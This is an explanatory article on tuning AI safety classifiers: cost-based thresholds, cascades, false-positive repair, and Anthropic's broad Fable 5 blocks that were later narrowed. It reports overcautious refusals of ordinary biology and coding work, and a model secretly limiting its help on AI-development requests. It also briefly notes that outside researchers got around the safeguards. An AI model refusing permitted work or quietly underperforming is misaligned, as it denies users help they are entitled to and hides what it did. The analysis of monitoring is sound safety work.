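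Synthetic test items can be too easy even when they are new. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that prompts written by language models tend to be cleaner and more uniform than those of real users, which makes classifiers look more accurate than they are. Real users misspell words, paste in fragments and switch languages, and a classifier may flag harmless messages for any of these.

Style can also reveal the label if harmful and benign test items come from different sources. Wu and colleagues took their safe prompts from WildChat and their unsafe ones from S-Eval, a collection of harmful requests disguised with techniques such as code injection. A guard could classify many of these prompts correctly by recognising the disguises. A better test would include harmless requests in the same disguises and harmful requests in the plain style of real users.

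A developer can check how much a test set differs from real traffic by training a small classifier to tell benign test items from benign live ones. If its accuracy is about 50%, it has found no obvious difference. If its accuracy is 95%, the false positive rate on the test set is a poor guide to the rate in use, and the developer should rely on the natural sample.

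## Choosing the threshold and repairing errors after release

Two operators can run the same classifier on similar traffic and reasonably choose different thresholds, because the same error may be more serious for one than for the other. Once the classifier is in use, it receives content that no test set contained, so the developer needs a way to find and correct new errors.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

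Suppose a post has a probability *p* of being harmful. Let *F* be the cost of flagging a benign post and *M* the cost of missing a harmful one. Flagging the post has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and letting it through has an expected cost of *pM*. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a harmful post is nine times as bad as flagging a benign one, the operator should flag any post with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so the operator doesn't need to measure how bad either error is on its own. Of ten posts that each have a 10% chance of being harmful, about nine are benign, so an operator who chooses this threshold accepts up to nine wrong flags to catch one more harmful post.

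The rule uses true probabilities, so scores from a model trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign examples need the base-rate correction first. If 2.7% of traffic is harmful, a 10% chance of harm corresponds to a raw score of about 0.80. The last column of the table uses the share of OpenAI's prompts that Markov and colleagues found to contain self-harm content.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false positive | Flag above this chance of harm | Raw score if 2.7% is harmful | Raw score if 0.04% is harmful |
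|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.973 | 0.9996 |
| 9 times | 10% | 0.80 | 0.996 |
| 36 times | 2.7% | 0.50 | 0.986 |
| 99 times | 1% | 0.27 | 0.962 |

An operator who leaves this model's threshold at 0.5 is therefore treating a miss as 36 times as bad as a false positive, perhaps without knowing it.

Some common rules for choosing a threshold also imply how many false positives are as bad as one miss. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) compared two such rules on classifiers of toxic text. The first maximises Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate, so it gives a percentage point of each the same weight. If 2.7% of a million posts are harmful, one percentage point is 270 of the harmful posts or 9,730 of the benign ones, so the rule treats one miss as being as bad as 36 false positives.

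The second rule sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful item, so that the classifier catches them all. Kezins and colleagues modelled where toxic texts fall in each classifier's internal representation and estimated how much of that region scored above the threshold. For a BERT classifier, the share was 55% under the first rule and 100% under the second. But the second rule doesn't account for the effect on benign users, and a single mislabelled item can set the threshold. If one harmless post with a harmful label scores 0.02, the classifier will flag everything that scores 0.02 or more. The dataset in this comparison had 10,000 harmful texts and only 100 benign ones, too few to measure a low false positive rate.

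### Separate thresholds and softer actions

A classifier that scores several kinds of harm needs a separate threshold for each, because base rates differ and because missing instructions for a biological weapon is far worse than missing a rude remark. If an operator used a raw score of 0.80 for both columns of the table, a self-harm flag at that score would have only a 0.16% chance of being correct. Such a flag would make sense only if missing a self-harm prompt were about 625 times as bad as a wrong flag.

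The cost of a false positive also depends on what happens after the flag. Suppose a platform can leave a post up, send it to a reviewer or remove it, at these costs in arbitrary units:

| Action | Cost if the post is harmful | Cost if the post is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it up | 90 | 0 |
| Send it to a reviewer | 2 | 2 |
| Remove it | 0 | 10 |

Without reviewers, the platform should remove posts with more than a 10% chance of harm. With reviewers, sending a post to review has the lowest expected loss when that chance is between 2.2% and 80%, and the platform should remove posts automatically only above 80%. This assumes that reviewers are always right and act before the post does damage. As their queue grows, the loss per review rises and the range narrows. At 9 units per review, the range disappears and the single 10% threshold returns.

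A guard model can send a flagged request to a weaker AI model instead of refusing it. If a needless refusal does a user 10 units of harm and a weaker answer does 2, the flagging threshold falls from 10% to 2.2%, assuming that the weaker model gives no dangerous help. Each wrong flag does less harm, but many more users are wrongly flagged. The harm is smaller only for users whom the weaker model can serve. A student asking about cell division may lose nothing, but a software engineer who is switched to the weaker model halfway through a task may have to start again.

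Operators can use two classifiers in sequence. The first takes little compute and screens everything at a low threshold. A more accurate one then examines whatever the first flags, using a high threshold. A false positive at the first stage therefore adds only some computing time.

### Production figures from Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses this arrangement in the second generation of its Constitutional Classifiers, guard models trained on examples that language models generate from a written policy on harmful and harmless content. The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the AI model's internal state. The probe escalates about 5.5% of exchanges, according to a United Nations University summary. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the whole system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. If both figures describe the same traffic, then out of a million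 exchanges the probe escalates about 55,000 and the system blocks about 500.

The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so it is roughly an upper limit on the false positive rate. UNU describes it as a fall from 0.38% in the first system, but that figure came from a separate test in 2025, in which Anthropic found no statistically significant rise in refusals on traffic from its Free and Pro users. The newer paper compares the systems directly in a table that the website OwnYourAI reproduces.

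| System | Share of production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final production system | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Refusals fell by about a third on this comparison, much less than the drop from 0.38% suggests. The final system refused slightly more than the earlier two-stage version but took far less compute to run.

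A classifier can have a low average error rate and still wrongly flag many specialists' questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first-generation classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level test. If one prompt in 1,000 were a graduate chemistry question, errors at that rate would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer chemistry questions for the same resistance to attack, which suggests that the smaller ones were not capable enough to tell difficult chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

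### Turning live errors into training data

Developers can find errors after release by labelling a sample of flagged traffic, but only if they have stored it. In June 2026, Anthropic began to require storing all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives. It said it would not train new Claude models on the data. Some business customers objected, and Anthropic later offered eligible business customers an exemption.

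Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a repair of this kind at IBM. They had trained a self-harm detector on posts from two Reddit forums, one about suicide and one for teenagers. 98% of its flags were correct on a test set from the same forums, but only 30% were correct on 20,000 entries from the logs of an AI system.

The researchers ran the detector on the logs and had people check the entries it flagged. They removed duplicates from the false positives, checked them for variety, and added them to the training data as a third, "neutral" class. In another version, these false positives replaced the teenagers' posts as the only benign class. The published rates imply that 89 of the 20,000 log entries were harmful, and the counts in the table are derived from the same rates.

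| Detector | Harmful entries caught | Benign entries flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 74 | 30% |
| False positives added as a third class | 83 | 18 | 82% |
| False positives as the only benign class | 85 | 28 | 75% |

Both repairs reduced misses as well as false positives, which is surprising because all the new examples were benign. The original detector may have learned to tell the two forums apart, and examples from the logs may have made it rely more on a message's meaning. The results could be worse on another product, since the new training examples came from the same logs as the benchmark. The benchmark also left out every entry on which the five annotators disagreed, probably including many boundary cases.

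Adding a false positive to the training data may teach the classifier little beyond that one message. *Clio* (2024), which introduces a tool for grouping similar conversations, reports that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. If a developer added one conversation about a troll, the classifier might still flag dragons. The repair should include similar benign examples, such as other creatures, other games, and questions with different wording or in other languages, much as *HaloGuard 1.0* includes benign examples close to each boundary of its policy. The repair should also include some harmful requests disguised as game statistics, so that the classifier doesn't learn to allow anything that looks like a game.

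Appeals also reveal false positives, but only those affecting people who know about the flag and object to it. An operator that reads only appeals may overlook false positives among users who write in a language its appeal form doesn't support. Posts from successful appeals are useful benign examples once someone has checked them against the policy. Posts from rejected appeals are less reliable as harmful examples, since TikTok and YouTube both rejected appeals over debunking videos and later admitted that the removals were mistakes.

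### What flagged traffic leaves out

A developer who labels only flagged items never finds the harmful items that the classifier missed. In Zhang and Ren's logs, checking every flagged entry would have turned up 74 benign entries and 32 harmful ones, but none of the 57 harmful entries that the original detector missed. If each round of training adds only corrected false positives, the classifier may gradually flag fewer items, both benign and harmful, and its precision could rise while it misses more harmful ones.

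In Zhang and Ren's tests, too, misses rose while precision stayed high. They had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts to imitate the machine-written text that the detector would encounter in use. The miss rate rose from 4% to 30%, while precision fell only from 98.1% to 97.3%. Some of the rise may have come from content lost in paraphrasing, because one published example leaves out much of the original post. Even so, a team that monitored only flagged items would have had almost no warning of the additional misses.

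Developers therefore have to label unflagged traffic as well. They can sample more heavily from items just below the threshold, where misses are more common, if they correct for this when estimating the miss rate. Suppose a classifier flags 40,000 of a million posts, another 40,000 score just below the threshold, and 920,000 score well below it. Annotators label 2,000 posts from each of the two unflagged groups and find 60 harmful posts in the group just below the threshold and one in the other. Each of the 60 represents 20 posts, and the one from the lower-scoring group represents 460, for an estimate of 1,660 missed posts. More than a quarter of that estimate depends on one post, so the true number could be quite different.

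User reports and searches by topic can find harmful content that the classifier missed and such a small sample would overlook. For each group of conversations, Anthropic's Clio compares the share that the safety classifiers flagged with the share that a separate automated system rated as concerning. A group with many concerning conversations and few flags may contain misses. Clio also found the opposite error, with the classifiers often flagging harmless conversations about choosing profile pictures. Both systems could make the same mistakes, so people still need to read examples from groups where the two systems agree.

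Traffic also changes after release. An election or a war can bring new vocabulary, and a new product feature can bring new kinds of request. A change in the base rate alone also shifts the appropriate threshold. If the harmful share of posts fell from 2.7% to 0.5%, the raw score that corresponds to a 10% chance of harm would rise from 0.80 to 0.96. An operator who kept the old threshold would flag posts with as little as about a 2% chance of being harmful. Labelling a fresh random sample at regular intervals would reveal the change.

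### Why Claude Fable 5 launched with broad blocks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that covered biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

The biology classifier blocked almost every biology question by design, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why. The company's tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmful and beneficial work can also look alike, since making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and skilled attackers can pose as researchers. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Anthropic judged a miss potentially catastrophic,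 and the fallback made each false positive less harmful, so the cost rule led to a very low threshold.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar choice in cybersecurity. Anthropic set the classifier to block a "safety margin" of requests that were probably benign, and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier launches. At the end of June, after outside researchers found a way around the safeguards, the company added a classifier that flagged even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

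Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. It also wrote that more than 95% of sessions "involve no fallback at all", so the 5% figure includes correct fallbacks as well as mistaken ones and is not a false positive rate. The figure also counts sessions instead of requests, so a session with ten blocked questions counts once. A biologist could lose access in nearly every session while the average across all users stayed below 5%.

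### Users' objections

The blocks became a running joke. Constantin quoted an observer who complained that even after the August update, Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Users also reported that harmless requests had stopped some sessions mid-task. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, the founder of an AI routing company, said that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

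The same threshold was more disruptive for software developers who used the model through its programming interface. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that a flag there led to a refusal unless the developer had set up a retry on Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the weaker model did answer, but independent testers had to search separate log entries to find out which model had answered.

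Critics also objected that when Fable 5 detected requests about developing advanced language models, it could limit the quality of its help without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison described a "huge outcry" over this, after which Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback. Hidden limits also deprive the developer of a source of corrections, because users who don't know that a classifier has wrongly flagged them cannot report the mistake.

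### How Anthropic narrowed the blocks

Anthropic announced the biology repair on August 7. Over several weeks, it had revised the classifier's written policy to describe permitted uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised policy, and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could then answer most questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, but it still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

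The August post says Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm, but it gives no miss rate. Suppose there had been 1,000 biology fallbacks, 50 of them on harmful requests, and the update cut the total to 150. The reduction would be 85% whether the remaining 150 included all 50 harmful requests or only 20.

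*BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused to assess toxin sequences and how often they refused to assess benign ones. Models can differ widely on one of these rates and hardly at all on the other.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Benign sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but less than a fifth as many benign sequences, which suggests that it separates the two better. Haiku 4.5's rates are consistent with a very high threshold. Anthropic's August figure alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better separation, a higher threshold or the narrower policy.

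The next model, Fable 5.1, was released on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes part of the drop to a policy change that allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Elsewhere, it describes the reduction as about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session, which would include correct interventions. It also applies the 85% reduction in biology to harmless elementary and medical questions, whereas the August post applied it to all biology fallbacks.

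| Announcement | Reported figure | What it counts | Evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| June launch | Less than 5% of sessions | All fallbacks | Attack tests, mainly in cybersecurity |
| August update | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks | A general assurance, with no rate |
| September launch | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity false positives, or all interventions | Near-complete detection on a set of harmful cybersecurity examples |

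Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the policy change lets the model search for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have. Anthropic does not report what share of earlier interventions concerned source code. If it were 400 of every 1,000, permitting that work would have removed those 400 interventions without making the classifier any more accurate.

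The card does report fewer blocks on work that was already meant to be allowed. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and found that Fable 5.1's classifier blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5's. It still blocked more than Opus 5's, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, the more capable model. The result depends on which sessions the language model classified as defensive, and users of the older models may have made different requests than Fable 5.1's users do.

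For a separate test on finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic used traffic that its own monitoring probes had flagged. This sample would exclude any request the probes missed, so the test could overstate how much harmful work the classifier catches.
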